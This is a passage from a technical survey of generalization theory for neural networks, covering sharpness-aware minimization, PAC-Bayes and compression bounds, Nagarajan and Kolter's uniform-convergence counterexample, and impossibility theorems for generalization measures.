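The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two numbers. A network that has learned this rule uses only those two numbers, whereas one that has memorized its training set may use all of them. Sharpness here means the sum of the loss curvatures, and the training algorithm is SAM with one example per batch. In theory, this version of SAM tends toward the less sharp solutions among those that fit the data.

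| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes |
| With a simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With biases and a simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias, a constant that a hidden unit adds to its input, lets a network memorize its training data perfectly. If each example has 30 binary inputs, a unit can count the inputs that match one stored training example and subtract the number that don't. The total is 30 for the stored example and at most 28 for any other, so a bias of −29 leaves the unit active for the stored example alone. A network with one such unit per training example gives the correct output for all of them and returns zero for everything else. Wen, Li and Ma prove that some memorizing network of this kind is as flat as any network that fits the data. They also prove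 that an equally flat network makes no errors on any example. Sharpness therefore can't distinguish a network that generalizes perfectly from one that only memorizes. Without a bias, a unit is active for about half of all possible examples, so the network can't memorize in this way.

In the case with biases alone, SAM failed, as expected if all it does is find flat solutions. (One section heading in the paper gives the opposite result, but the summary table and the introduction both list this case as a failure.) With layer normalization added, some flat solutions still generalize poorly, but SAM found one that generalizes well. Something besides low sharpness must explain this, and Wen and colleagues, who had expected SAM to fail here too, don't know what it is.

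These results show that SAM's success in one setting is not enough to establish that flatness caused it. They come from toy networks on an artificial puzzle, so flatness may still matter in an image classifier.

### Helping in training and predicting the gap

The evidence so far suggests that a measure can be a good training objective but a bad predictor, and vision transformers may be the clearest case. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAM was particularly helpful for vision transformers on ImageNet, yet sharpness did not predict the test error of the 56 vision transformers described in the previous section.

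"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" tests two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness and test error rise and fall together. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalize well, though some sharp networks may too. The weak hypothesis would be enough to justify SAM, because training for flatness would then lead to networks that generalize well. The experiments supported neither. Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones consistently did worse on unusual test images such as sketches. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning with a large learning rate made the networks flatter but also damaged the robust features that CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset.

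A poor correlation between sharpness and test error is compatible with the results for SAM. A correlation study compares networks that differ in learning rate, augmentation, dropout and other settings, all of which change both sharpness and test error. An experiment with SAM holds these settings fixed and changes only whether SAM is used. If the other settings influence test error more strongly than sharpness does, ranking the networks by sharpness will predict their test error poorly, even if lowering sharpness always helps a little.

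All four combinations of the two criteria occur.

| Predicts performance | Helps as an objective | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sharpness in small convolutional image classifiers |
| No | Yes | Spectral norms in convolutional classifiers; sharpness in vision transformers |
| Yes | No | PAC-Bayes certificates on MNIST |
| No | No | Sum of curvatures in the puzzle network with biases |

Most rows combine experiments on different networks, so the table shows that a measure can meet one criterion and fail another but gives little evidence of how often this happens. The 2019 correlation study and the SAM experiments, for example, both used CIFAR-10 but different architectures. Only the last row comes from a single paper that answers both questions with the same networks.

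### How training on a measure can break its correlation

A measure's correlation with the generalization gap holds for the networks that ordinary training produces. Training to lower the measure produces different networks, and the correlation can disappear in several ways.

Training may lower the measure without changing the function the network computes. In the one-unit network, an algorithm that prefers flat solutions will drift from the weights (10, 0.1) toward (1, 1), which lowers sharpness but not test error. The correlation between the measure and the generalization gap may also have come from a third factor such as depth, in which case lowering the measure at a fixed depth leaves the actual cause of the smaller gap unchanged.

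Lowering the measure may instead conflict with learning. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same networks on four objectives and computed the same certificate for each, which allows a direct check. Three of the objectives come from bounds. The fourth, from an earlier method called Bayes by Backprop, multiplies the divergence by 0.1, which lets the network move further from the prior. The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 set-ups, with all numbers in percent.

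| Objective | 9 layers: certificate | 9 layers: test error | 15 layers: certificate | 15 layers: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic bound | 29.0 | 25.4 | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Quadratic bound | 30.3 | 24.5 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| Lambda bound | 37.3 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 14.4 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 86.3 | 22.0 | 55.7 | 14.1 |

Ranking the four objectives from tightest to loosest certificate also ranks them from highest to lowest test error, in all six CIFAR-10 set-ups in the paper (three depths, each with two ways of training the prior). Some of the differences in test error are within the noise of a 10,000-image test set, but six identical orderings are unlikely to be due to chance, even if the set-ups are not fully independent. Among runs that shared one objective and differed in their settings, the certificate tracked test error well, so it would have been a sensible guide for choosing a learning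 rate but not for choosing an objective.

A proven bound has one advantage over an empirical measure such as sharpness: training a network to lower it can't push a valid certificate below the real error unless the sample is unlucky. The certificate of 86.3% is a poor guide to the error of 22.0%, but it is still true. Sharpness has no such guarantee. A later section covers a proof that minimizing a bound's complexity term can undermine the bound in another way.

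### What people use

Weight decay is the only one of these penalties used routinely in training almost everywhere, and AdamW has it built in. Its popularity has little to do with theory, since the weight norm is a poor predictor of the gap and, in normalized networks, weight decay acts mainly through its effect on the step size.

SAM is a reasonable choice for image classifiers when labelled data are limited or some labels are wrong, and there is enough compute for the extra gradient. Researchers are still modifying it. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another definition of sharpness as a predictor of generalization, cites "friendly" and "tilted" versions of SAM from 2024.

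The case for SAM is weaker for large language models. SAM would roughly double the compute needed for a training run, or halve the number of steps for the same compute. A language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times during pretraining, so the gap between training and test loss is small and a regularizer can do little to reduce it. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* reports a negative correlation between sharpness and the gap in GPT-2 models, which removes the main reason to expect SAM to help but doesn't prove that it would fail. Settling the question requires experiments that compare SAM with a well-tuned AdamW at equal compute.

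Such methods are more promising for fine-tuning, because the datasets are small and the network is trained on them for several passes. Foret and colleagues found gains on every image dataset they tried, though the gains were often small. For an EfficientNet pretrained on a very large image dataset, the error fell from 11.8% to 11.39% on ImageNet and from 0.34% to 0.30% on CIFAR-10.

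## What a bound must do to explain generalization

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues proved that one of their networks misreads at most 1.6% of handwritten digits. Few people would call that an explanation, because most of the learning happened while they trained the prior, and the bound takes the prior as given. Value for theory, the remaining criterion, must therefore involve more than a small number. A bound can offer four things:

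- a guarantee, meaning a theorem that holds with a stated probability;
- a number close to the true error;
- the right trends, so that the bound rises and falls with the error when someone changes the data or the network;
- a named mechanism, meaning a property of the network, the data or the training that keeps the error small.

Few bounds combine a guarantee, a value close to the true error, the right trends and a mechanism. An error count on a test set has the first three but provides no mechanism. The VC dimension bound has a guarantee and a mechanism (a class of functions too small to fit arbitrary labels), but for large networks its value is useless, and it grows with network size while the error doesn't. Magnitude-aware sharpness, the best predictor in 2019, follows many trends, but Valle-Pérez and Louis note that no theorem accounts for its success.

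### When a guarantee is worthless

The PAC-Bayes bound from the first section becomes vacuous when the divergence between posterior and prior is too large. For 50,000 training examples and 99% confidence, a divergence of 200,000 gives an upper bound of about 141% on the gap, which can never exceed 100% anyway.

Part of this absurdity comes from the square root in that formula, which is a convenient approximation. For a network with no training errors, the more exact version is

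$$-\ln(1-\text{error})\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

and Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that solving it directly for the error always gives less than 100%.

| Divergence | Square-root version | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 115,000 | 107% | 90% |
| 200,000 | 141% | 98% |

The middle row illustrates vacuity. With ten classes, a random label carries ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information, so memorizing 50,000 of them requires a divergence of about 115,000 nats. A network that has memorized random labels has a true error of 90%, which a valid bound must allow for. Any divergence above 115,000 nats therefore leaves open the possibility that the network has memorized every label. A bound of 98% is as useless as one of 141%, even though only the second exceeds 100%.

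Below that point, tightness is a matter of degree. A bound of 9.5% for a network with a true error of 1% rules out memorization but is too loose to help choose between two good networks.

### Two lists of requirements

Valle-Pérez and Louis's seven criteria, mentioned earlier in connection with scoring, are the most detailed list of what a theory's predictions should do. The table gives an example of each.

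| Criterion | Example of what the theory should get right |
|---|---|
| Data complexity | The same network makes more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and still more if some labels are wrong |
| Training-set size | The error often falls as a power of the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the dataset |
| Architecture | Convolutional networks with pooling (summarizing neighbouring signals) usually do better than those without |
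| Optimizer | Changing the batch size, learning rate or training algorithm can change the error |
| Closeness | The predicted error is below 100% and near the true one |
| Computability | Someone searching through many architectures can afford to compute it |
| Rigour | A theorem backs the prediction, and its assumptions hold where people apply it |

None of the older families of bounds reviewed meets all seven criteria. The VC dimension meets only two, computability and rigour. Norm and margin bounds meet those two and also distinguish easy data from hard data, but every one published for deep networks by 2020 was vacuous. Flatness-based measures track the effects of data complexity, training-set size and optimizer settings fairly well, but are less reliable across architectures.

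Vaishnavh Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, starts from the reasons for wanting a bound. For each reason, it discusses what information the bound may use and how to judge the bound.

| Reason | Information allowed | How to judge the bound |
|---|---|---|
| To explain | Only what the training algorithm had | Whether it moves with the gap as conditions change |
| To predict | Anything useful, such as unlabelled images | Closeness, or the right order of networks |
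| To improve training | Whatever the improved algorithm will have | The performance of the new networks |

The seven criteria don't limit what information a measure may use, so a test-set estimate would pass all of them. Valle-Pérez and Louis exclude it only because they restrict themselves to quantities computed from the training set. Nagarajan's thesis gives a reason for that restriction. The puzzle is why a network does well on images it was not trained on, and answering with an estimate from held-out images amounts to saying that it does well on new data because it does well on new data.

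The thesis also contains a case that challenges this rule. Nagarajan trained the same kind of network twice and found that the rate at which the two copies disagreed on unlabelled images was very close to the test error. To see why, suppose that, over many training runs, 90% of the networks call a certain kind of picture a cat and 10% call it a dog, and that 90% of such pictures do show cats. A random network is wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them, and two random networks disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The equality depends on the networks being calibrated as a group, so that the share voting "cat" matches the share of real cats. The disagreement rate predicts test error very well, but it uses information the training algorithm never had. By the end of the thesis, Nagarajan questions whether an explanation has to do without such information.

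Both lists involve trade-offs. Someone deploying a network where errors are dangerous needs a tight, proven bound and can accept a slow computation. For explanation, the thesis values correct trends over tightness, because proofs treat constant factors loosely and a slightly oversized factor can push an otherwise sound error bound above 100%. It treats a wrong dependence on training-set size as a more basic flaw than missing a small effect of the learning rate, but concedes that how much each trend should count is partly subjective.

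### Bounds that grow while the error falls

Many bounds have the wrong dependence on training-set size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five requirements for a bound. It should be small, vary with width and depth as the gap does, apply to the network that SGD learned, and increase with the share of random labels. No bound known at the time met all four of these requirements. The fifth, which they thought had been largely overlooked, is that the bound should decrease with the number of training examples at the same rate as the error.

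To check it, they trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using one example per step. They stopped when the networks classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable. Then they computed two well-known bounds, both roughly of the form

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt m}\ \prod_{i}\lVert W_i\rVert_2\ \times\ \text{distance from the initial weights}$$

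where $m$ is the number of training examples, $\gamma$ is the margin and the distance is measured relative to the size of each layer. The $\sqrt m$ should make the bound shrink as data accumulate. But the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and the plain distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. Overall the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, while the test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$. With ten times as much data, the bounds were therefore almost five times as large and the test error was down to 37% of its earlier value.

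The crude VC-dimension bound doesn't have this problem, because its numerator depends only on the architecture. Theorists replaced the number of weights with norms to make the bounds smaller, but this introduced a hidden dependence on the amount of data.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried some obvious ways to repair the bounds. Requiring a larger margin didn't help. Measuring distance from a better central point wouldn't help either, because networks trained from the same starting weights on two separate samples also ended up farther apart as the samples grew. The bounds did behave better with larger batches. The failure isn't universal among norm-based measures, since most of those that Dziugaite and colleagues tested correctly reflected the effect of training-set size.

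### A good classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the fault lay in the method of proof common to all these bounds, *uniform convergence*. If someone fixes a network in advance, its training error is close to its true error for most training sets. Each network has its own small share of unlucky training sets, though, and training might choose exactly the network for which the given set is unlucky. Uniform convergence removes this danger by covering all candidate networks at once:

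$$\Pr_S\Big[\ \max_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\,\text{error}(h)-\text{error on }S(h)\,\big|\le\epsilon\ \Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $\mathcal H$ is the set of candidates and $\epsilon$ is the bound. Fewer candidates allow a smaller $\epsilon$. The random-label experiment showed that $\mathcal H$ can't contain everything a large network can express. The natural hope was to keep only the networks that training reaches on real data.

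Their example restricts $\mathcal H$ as far as possible, to the classifiers that training produces from this source of data. All of them have almost no true error, yet uniform convergence still fails.

The classifier is linear, and each input has two parts. A few coordinates encode the label, with opposite values for the two classes. The rest, which far outnumber the training examples, are random noise. Training starts from zero weights, adds each positive example to them and subtracts each negative one. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, Nagarajan and Kolter's definitions give the following scores, where a positive total means a correct answer.

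| Input | From the label coordinates | From the noise coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | typically within 1 of zero | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The weights on the noise coordinates are a sum of the training examples' own noise, so they match each training example strongly and a new example hardly at all. The classifier gets fewer than one new example in 10,000 wrong. The last row is the key to the argument, which has four steps:

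1. Reverse the noise in every training example and keep the labels. The noise is symmetric around zero, so this mirrored training set is exactly as likely as the original.
2. The classifier trained on the original set gets every example in the mirrored set wrong.
3. Uniform convergence may ignore a share δ of all training sets, but it must ignore the same sets for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, it drops at most a quarter of the sets, and the mirror images of those make up at most another quarter. At least half of all training sets therefore stay in along with their mirror images.
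4. Take such a set. The classifier trained on it has a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on the mirrored set, so $\epsilon$ must be nearly 1.

Adding a bound on the weight norm doesn't fix the proof. The norm in this example is $6\sqrt m$, and the standard bounds for linear classifiers divide the norm by $\sqrt m$, which gives 6 regardless of the number of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and its test error fell steadily with more data. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Its decision boundary was roughly correct almost everywhere but bent the wrong way next to the training points.

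Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks learn something simple on a large scale, with many small irregularities around the training data. These irregularities hardly affect the test error, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights would leave a classifier with only a few weights and a tight bound, but that bound would not apply to the classifier that training produced.

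### Ways around the result

The example is consistent with the textbook theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, learnability requires success on every possible data distribution, whereas the puzzle about deep networks concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

The main objection to Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is that they designed the data to make the proof technique fail. The theorem does not rule out tight bounds of the same kind on photographs. Valle-Pérez and Louis raise this objection first, then list ways to avoid the failure even on the designed data.

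One option is to use one-sided bounds, since only an error that exceeds the training error needs a limit. The classifier does far worse on the mirrored set than on new examples, so a one-sided bound would not count that discrepancy. Another option is to let the set of candidates depend on the training set and admit only classifiers that fit it perfectly. The classifier trained on the original data gets the mirrored data wrong, so it would not be a candidate there. Valle-Pérez and Louis also cite Negrea and colleagues (2019), who apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier and then bound the difference between the two classifiers' errors. In the linear example, the stand-in could be the classifier without its noise weights.

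Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds. They argue that existing techniques are two-sided in practice, that even the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network have the same problem, and that nobody has an easy way to make these tools one-sided. They leave open whether explicit regularization such as weight decay would restore uniform convergence. So a bound that uses only the size of the learned weights may not reflect a network's good generalization at all, but the example doesn't show that this happens on ordinary images. The evidence on real data comes from the MNIST experiment, where the result depended on the batch size.

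### The probability of fitting the data by chance

Valle-Pérez and Louis's own bound is one-sided and applies only to networks that fit their training data, so it avoids the problem. They use a two-class task and ask how likely it is that an untrained network with random weights would label all $m$ training examples correctly. This probability $P(S)$ is the *marginal likelihood*. Now draw a network at random from those that do fit the data. Then, except with probability δ₁ over the training set and δ₂ over the draw,

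$$-\ln(1-\text{error})<\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln m+\ln\frac1{\delta_1}+\ln\frac1{\delta_2}}{m-1}$$

For 10,000 examples, with both failure probabilities at 1%, the formula gives:

| Chance that random weights fit the data | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (like coin tosses) | 50% |
| 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 11% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.5% |

If random networks match the labels no better than coin tosses would, the bound equals the error of guessing. All these probabilities are tiny, but 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is far larger than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the chance that coin tosses match 10,000 binary labels. The excess measures how well the architecture suits the data before training. The bound therefore explains generalization by the architecture's bias toward certain functions, usually simple ones.

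The bound depends on the function a network computes and not on the weights that represent it, so rescaling the weights in a way that changes sharpness but not the function leaves the bound unchanged. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them. A bound based on functions is therefore at least as tight as the corresponding bound based on weights.

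#### Why the bound follows the learning curve

The chance of fitting $m+1$ examples is the chance of fitting the first $m$ times the chance of then getting the next one right, which is 1 minus the error. Multiplying these factors and taking logarithms gives, for small errors,

$$\ln\frac1{P(S)}\approx\sum_{k<m}\text{error after }k\text{ examples}$$

Dividing this by $m$ gives the average error over the learning curve up to that point. If the error falls as $m^{-\alpha}$, the average is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the final error. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound would be about twice the true error at every size, so it would fall at the same rate. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version of this for large training sets, under assumptions about how the errors vary. On such learning curves, therefore, no valid bound could improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

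#### What the bound captures

Over 1,000 experiments tested the bound with 19 architectures, from fully connected networks to 50-layer ResNets, on two-class versions of five image datasets. The bound rose as more labels were corrupted, and with enough training data it usually ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. As training sets grew, it fell at close to the same rate as the error. On one dataset of handwritten characters, it correctly predicted that average pooling beats max pooling and that both beat no pooling. Across modern architectures, the bound and the error were clearly correlated, though the differences in error were small.

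#### What it misses

The theorem concerns a random network that fits the data, but SGD doesn't choose a network in quite that way. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite evidence, though not a proof, that the two choices give similar functions. They also compute $P(S)$ by treating the network as infinitely wide, which turns it into a Gaussian process. This approximation has no guaranteed bound on its error, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, which limits the method in practice to around 100,000 examples.

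The infinite-width calculation ignores the optimizer and can't show any effect of width. Zhang and Louis point out a more important omission, feature learning, in which a network develops internal representations suited to its data during training. A Gaussian process has fixed representations, but on some datasets feature learning strongly affects how fast the error falls as the training set grows.

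The bound therefore explains much of why large networks generalize at all, but not why one training recipe does better than another. Valle-Pérez and Louis treat these as separate questions. Most of the measures in earlier sections were attempts to answer the second, which may be one reason they look so much worse.

### Does a tight bound explain anything?

Another way to get small bounds is compression. If someone can describe a trained network in few bits and it still does well, there isn't room in the description for 50,000 memorized labels. The simplest version assigns a probability $P(h)$ to every possible network $h$ before seeing the data. For any network without training errors,

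$$\text{error}\le\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}$$

If the probability assigned to a network halves with every extra bit in its description, a network described in 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) has a bound of about 11% with 50,000 examples. At 166,000 bits, the number needed to memorize 50,000 random ten-class labels, the bound is 230%.

Arora and colleagues (2018) showed that networks whose outputs barely change under small changes to their weights can be compressed into networks with fewer parameters. The resulting bound was tighter than earlier ones, but it applied only to the compressed network and, as Valle-Pérez and Louis note, was still vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) combined compression with PAC-Bayes and obtained the tightest bounds at the time, which they argue are tight enough to explain generalization.

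#### The objection to compression bounds

Zhang and Louis disagree, and they examine the bound's two terms separately. The first is the training error of the compressed, or *quantized*, network, whose weights take only a limited set of values. Ordinary networks reach almost zero training error, but this error was large, and it grew with the training set until it tracked the quantized network's test error. Much of the bound's closeness therefore comes from the quantized network making nearly as many mistakes on its training data as on new data.

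The other term, the divergence, barely changed with the number of training examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that it doesn't capture how the difficulty of learning changes with more data. If the divergence stays at 1,000, the square-root formula adds about 22 percentage points to the training error with 10,000 examples and 10 with 50,000. That decrease comes entirely from dividing by a larger number of examples.

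A defender could accept both observations and reject the conclusion. If a network has learned a fixed rule, we would expect its description to stay the same length as the training set grows, and that constant length does explain why the network's gap shrinks. The objection is stronger on the point that Nagarajan and Kolter raised about deleting the noise weights, because the explanation covers the compressed network but not the original, which fits its training data almost perfectly. How much this matters depends on how similar the two networks are. If the compressed network is nearly as accurate, that is good evidence that most of what the original learned is simple, but if its error is much higher, the rest of the original's ability remains unexplained.

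Zhang and Louis also mention a more general worry, which they trace to Arora and colleagues, that optimizing a bound may improve its value but make it less insightful. The risk certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues are a clear example, since the tightest ones resemble held-out estimates.

#### Is there anything left to explain?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Lotfi's co-authors, argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that theory already explains most of what people find puzzling. In his view, a model can be able to express almost anything and still generalize well, as long as it prefers simple solutions that fit the data. The bound for describable networks above illustrates this, because it depends on the prior probability of the network that training found and has no term for the number of possible networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite an earlier form of the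 argument by Wilson and Izmailov (2020), who warned against confusing a model's flexibility with its complexity. For example, many Gaussian processes can fit nearly any function and still generalize well.

The puzzle also predates deep learning and occurs outside it. Nagarajan's thesis traces it to the 1990s and lists kernel methods, boosting (which combines many weak classifiers) and even linear regression with more input features than examples as cases where a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data.

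Wilson convincingly answers the claim that large networks contradict learning theory. The case is less complete as an explanation of why they succeed, because the bound applies after training has found a simple solution and doesn't explain why training found it. According to the thesis, it is typical for one person to show that a property of the weights implies a small error and leave someone else to explain why SGD produces that property. Researchers can answer both questions at once for linear regression, where they can write down the solution that training reaches and calculate its error directly, but they generally can't do this for deep networks.

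#### Language models

Deciding what counts as an example is difficult in bounds for language models, because the usual theorems need independent examples. Documents are roughly independent, but the tokens within a document (words or pieces of words) are not. There are far more tokens than documents, so the bound depends heavily on which are counted as examples.

A model with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes 28 billion bits to describe. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the model is trained on a billion documents, the square-root formula allows a gap of 3.1, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1. If the trillion tokens in those documents were counted as the examples instead, the formula would allow a gap of about 0.1.

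In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds for language models, counting each document as one sample. To get these bounds, they had to compress the models so severely that the models generated poor text. In a 2024 paper they counted tokens instead, using theorems for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. This allowed milder compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. The bounds only concern how well the model predicts the next token in contexts taken from the training text. They don't cover new kinds of prompt, where users would most like a guarantee.

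## Why no measure can be accurate in every setting

Every bound so far is loose in some setting. Some exceed 100%, and others become tight only after heavy compression or after most of the learning has gone into the prior. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that for over-parameterized networks, no formula can be accurate for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Nagarajan and Kolter's earlier result limits one method of proof, while this one applies to any formula, however it is proved.

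### Uniformly tight bounds and estimable classes

The theorems concern bounds of the form

$$\text{error}(h)\le\text{training error}(h)+C(h,S)$$

where $h$ is the learned function, $S$ is the training set and $C$ is any complexity term, such as one built from norms or sharpness. A bound is *uniformly tight* if the right-hand side is close to the true error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

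A related idea is easier to work with. A class of functions is *estimable* with accuracy ε if some formula $\mathcal E$ satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathcal E(h,S)-\text{error}(h)\,\big|<\epsilon$$

with high probability, again for every algorithm and every distribution. The distributions here are those that some function in the class labels perfectly. In the 2024 conference version, the same researchers prove that the two ideas match up to a factor of two. A bound that is tight to within ε is itself an estimator with accuracy ε. Conversely, adding ε to an estimator gives a bound that is tight to within 2ε. To rule out uniformly tight bounds, it is therefore enough to show that a class is not estimable.

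A held-out set would solve the problem at once, but the estimator gets only the learned function and the training set.

A class is "over-parameterized" here if no algorithm can learn all of its tasks from the available examples. Gastpar and colleagues show that this is true when the class's VC dimension is much larger than the number of examples, as it is for many large networks.

### An algorithm that exploits the bound

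Suppose there are only ten possible pictures, all equally likely, and each shows a cat or a dog. A network can express all 1,024 ways of labelling them and has seen the labels of four, so 64 labellings fit its training data. Let $C$ be the complexity term in any generalization bound that always holds.

1. Let an algorithm choose, among the 64 labellings, the one with the lowest $C$.
2. The training data contain no information about the other six pictures. Averaged over the 64 possible truths, the algorithm gets three of the six wrong, an error of 30%. For at least one truth, its error must therefore be 30% or more.
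3. The training error is zero and the bound holds, so $C$ is at least 30% for the chosen labelling.
4. The true labelling also fits the four pictures, so it was among the candidates. Its $C$ can't be lower than that of the chosen one, so it is at least 30% too.
5. Another algorithm might happen to output the true labelling every time. It makes no mistakes, but the bound allows it an error of 30%.

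The algorithm in step 1 is an extreme form of training on a measure. A valid $C$ has to be large even for some functions that generalize perfectly, because somebody could search for functions with a low $C$.

### How far off an estimate must be

The ten-picture argument finds one bad combination of algorithm and data, which might be a freak case. The main theorem of Gastpar and colleagues shows that such cases are common. If a class has a large VC dimension $d$ and the training set has $n\le d/2$ examples, no estimator can reliably come closer to the true error than about

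$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

With $n=d/2$ this is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points, minus a correction that vanishes as $d$ grows. With 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of one million, it is about 24 points.

The proof compares two ways of producing a learned function. Both start by picking a random true labelling of $d$ pictures and drawing a training set from it. In the first, the learned function is the true labelling itself, and in the second, it is a random choice among all the labellings that fit the training set. Each pair of training set and learned function has the same probability in both cases, because the true labelling is itself a random labelling that fits the training set.

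The estimator receives only that combination, so its output has the same distribution in both cases. But the true error is zero in the first case and about $(d-n)/2d$ in the second. An estimator that outputs zero is off by that amount in the second case, and one that outputs the midpoint is off by about $(d-n)/4d$ in both.

Gastpar and colleagues summarize the result as a failure on at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution. The proof uses two collections of randomly chosen labellings, and the estimator must fail in about half the cases within at least one of them. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a bound fails in half of the situations people meet. The pictures could be an ordinary set such as CIFAR-10, as Gastpar and colleagues stress, but the labels would not be natural. Almost all possible labellings of a set of photographs look random, and the one that marks which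 photographs show frogs is a rare exception.

The theorem still helps explain why valid bounds are so often loose. A bound with no stated restrictions has to hold for random labels as well as true ones. If the learned function and the training set aren't enough to tell which case applies, the bound has to be large enough to cover random labels.

### When the estimator knows the algorithm

Knowing how a network was trained can make its true error much easier to estimate. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same function, the training error is already an excellent estimate of the true error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also study estimators that receive a complete description of the learning algorithm. They prove that if an algorithm learns a sufficiently rich family of functions well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions.

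The main example uses parity functions. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity either matches the true one on every input or is no better than guessing.

Take inputs of three bits and an algorithm that prefers parities of the first two. It receives two training examples:

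| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

Exactly two parity functions, "copy the first bit" and "copy the third bit", fit the data. The algorithm prefers the first and outputs it. Its error is 0% if the true function is "copy the first bit" and 50% if it is "copy the third bit". An estimator given both the data and the algorithm still can't distinguish these cases. Its safest estimate is 25%, which is off by 25 points either way.

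The general proof has the same form. It needs one family of tasks that the algorithm learns, another that it doesn't, and a substantial chance that both produce the same training set. If the algorithm's error is at most ε on the first family and at least α on the second, any estimate is off by at least $(\alpha-\epsilon)/2$ in one of the two cases.

With more classes, the possible errors are farther apart. Gastpar and colleagues replace the bits with integers from 0 to 10 and the parity with a weighted sum modulo 11, which gives 11 labels, about as many as in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Two different functions of this kind agree on only one input in 11, so the error is either 0 or about 91%, and an estimate halfway between them is off by about 45 percentage points in either case.

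| Tasks | What the estimator receives | Size of the miss | How often, on some task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, any number of examples below the number of bits | Data and algorithm | 25 points | At least 14% of training sets |
| Parity, deterministic algorithm, six or more examples | Data and algorithm | 25 points | At least 32% |
| Sums modulo 11 | Data and algorithm | 45 points | Over 40% |

In the last row, choosing 0 or 91% at random would be right half the time, so even the best estimator is only slightly better than random guessing.

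These results hold for algorithms that use all their data to choose a function. With $n$ examples, the preferred family contains $2^n$ parities, so the $n$ binary labels are just enough to pick one and leave no information for checking whether the true function is in the family. If the family had only $2^{n-10}$ members, the chance that any of them would fit all $n$ examples when the true function was outside the family would be at most 1 in 1,024. A perfect fit would therefore be strong evidence of success, and the theorem would no longer apply.

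For each kind of data, it is still unknown whether practical networks are in the first situation or the second. Fully connected networks can represent parities, and SGD provably learns a suitable family of them on some specially designed architectures. Gastpar and colleagues reasonably conclude that the theorem is relevant to at least some neural networks. Photographs differ from parities, though, because changing one pixel almost never changes the correct label, while flipping any one bit always flips a parity. The theorem also allows a bound to be tight on photographs and loose on parities.

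### What the theorems leave possible

Good ranking doesn't require numerical accuracy, so the theorems don't contradict the correlations that Jiang and colleagues found for some measures. But the three-bit example shows that perfect ranking in every setting is also impossible. "Copy the first bit" and "copy the third bit" both fit the data, and either could be the truth, so whichever one a measure prefers, it prefers the worse function on some task. A measure can rank networks well only where its preferences suit the data, and experiments are needed to find those settings. The failures behind the robust sign-errors of Dziugaite and colleagues provide such evidence because they occurred in ordinary image classifiers, not constructed tasks.

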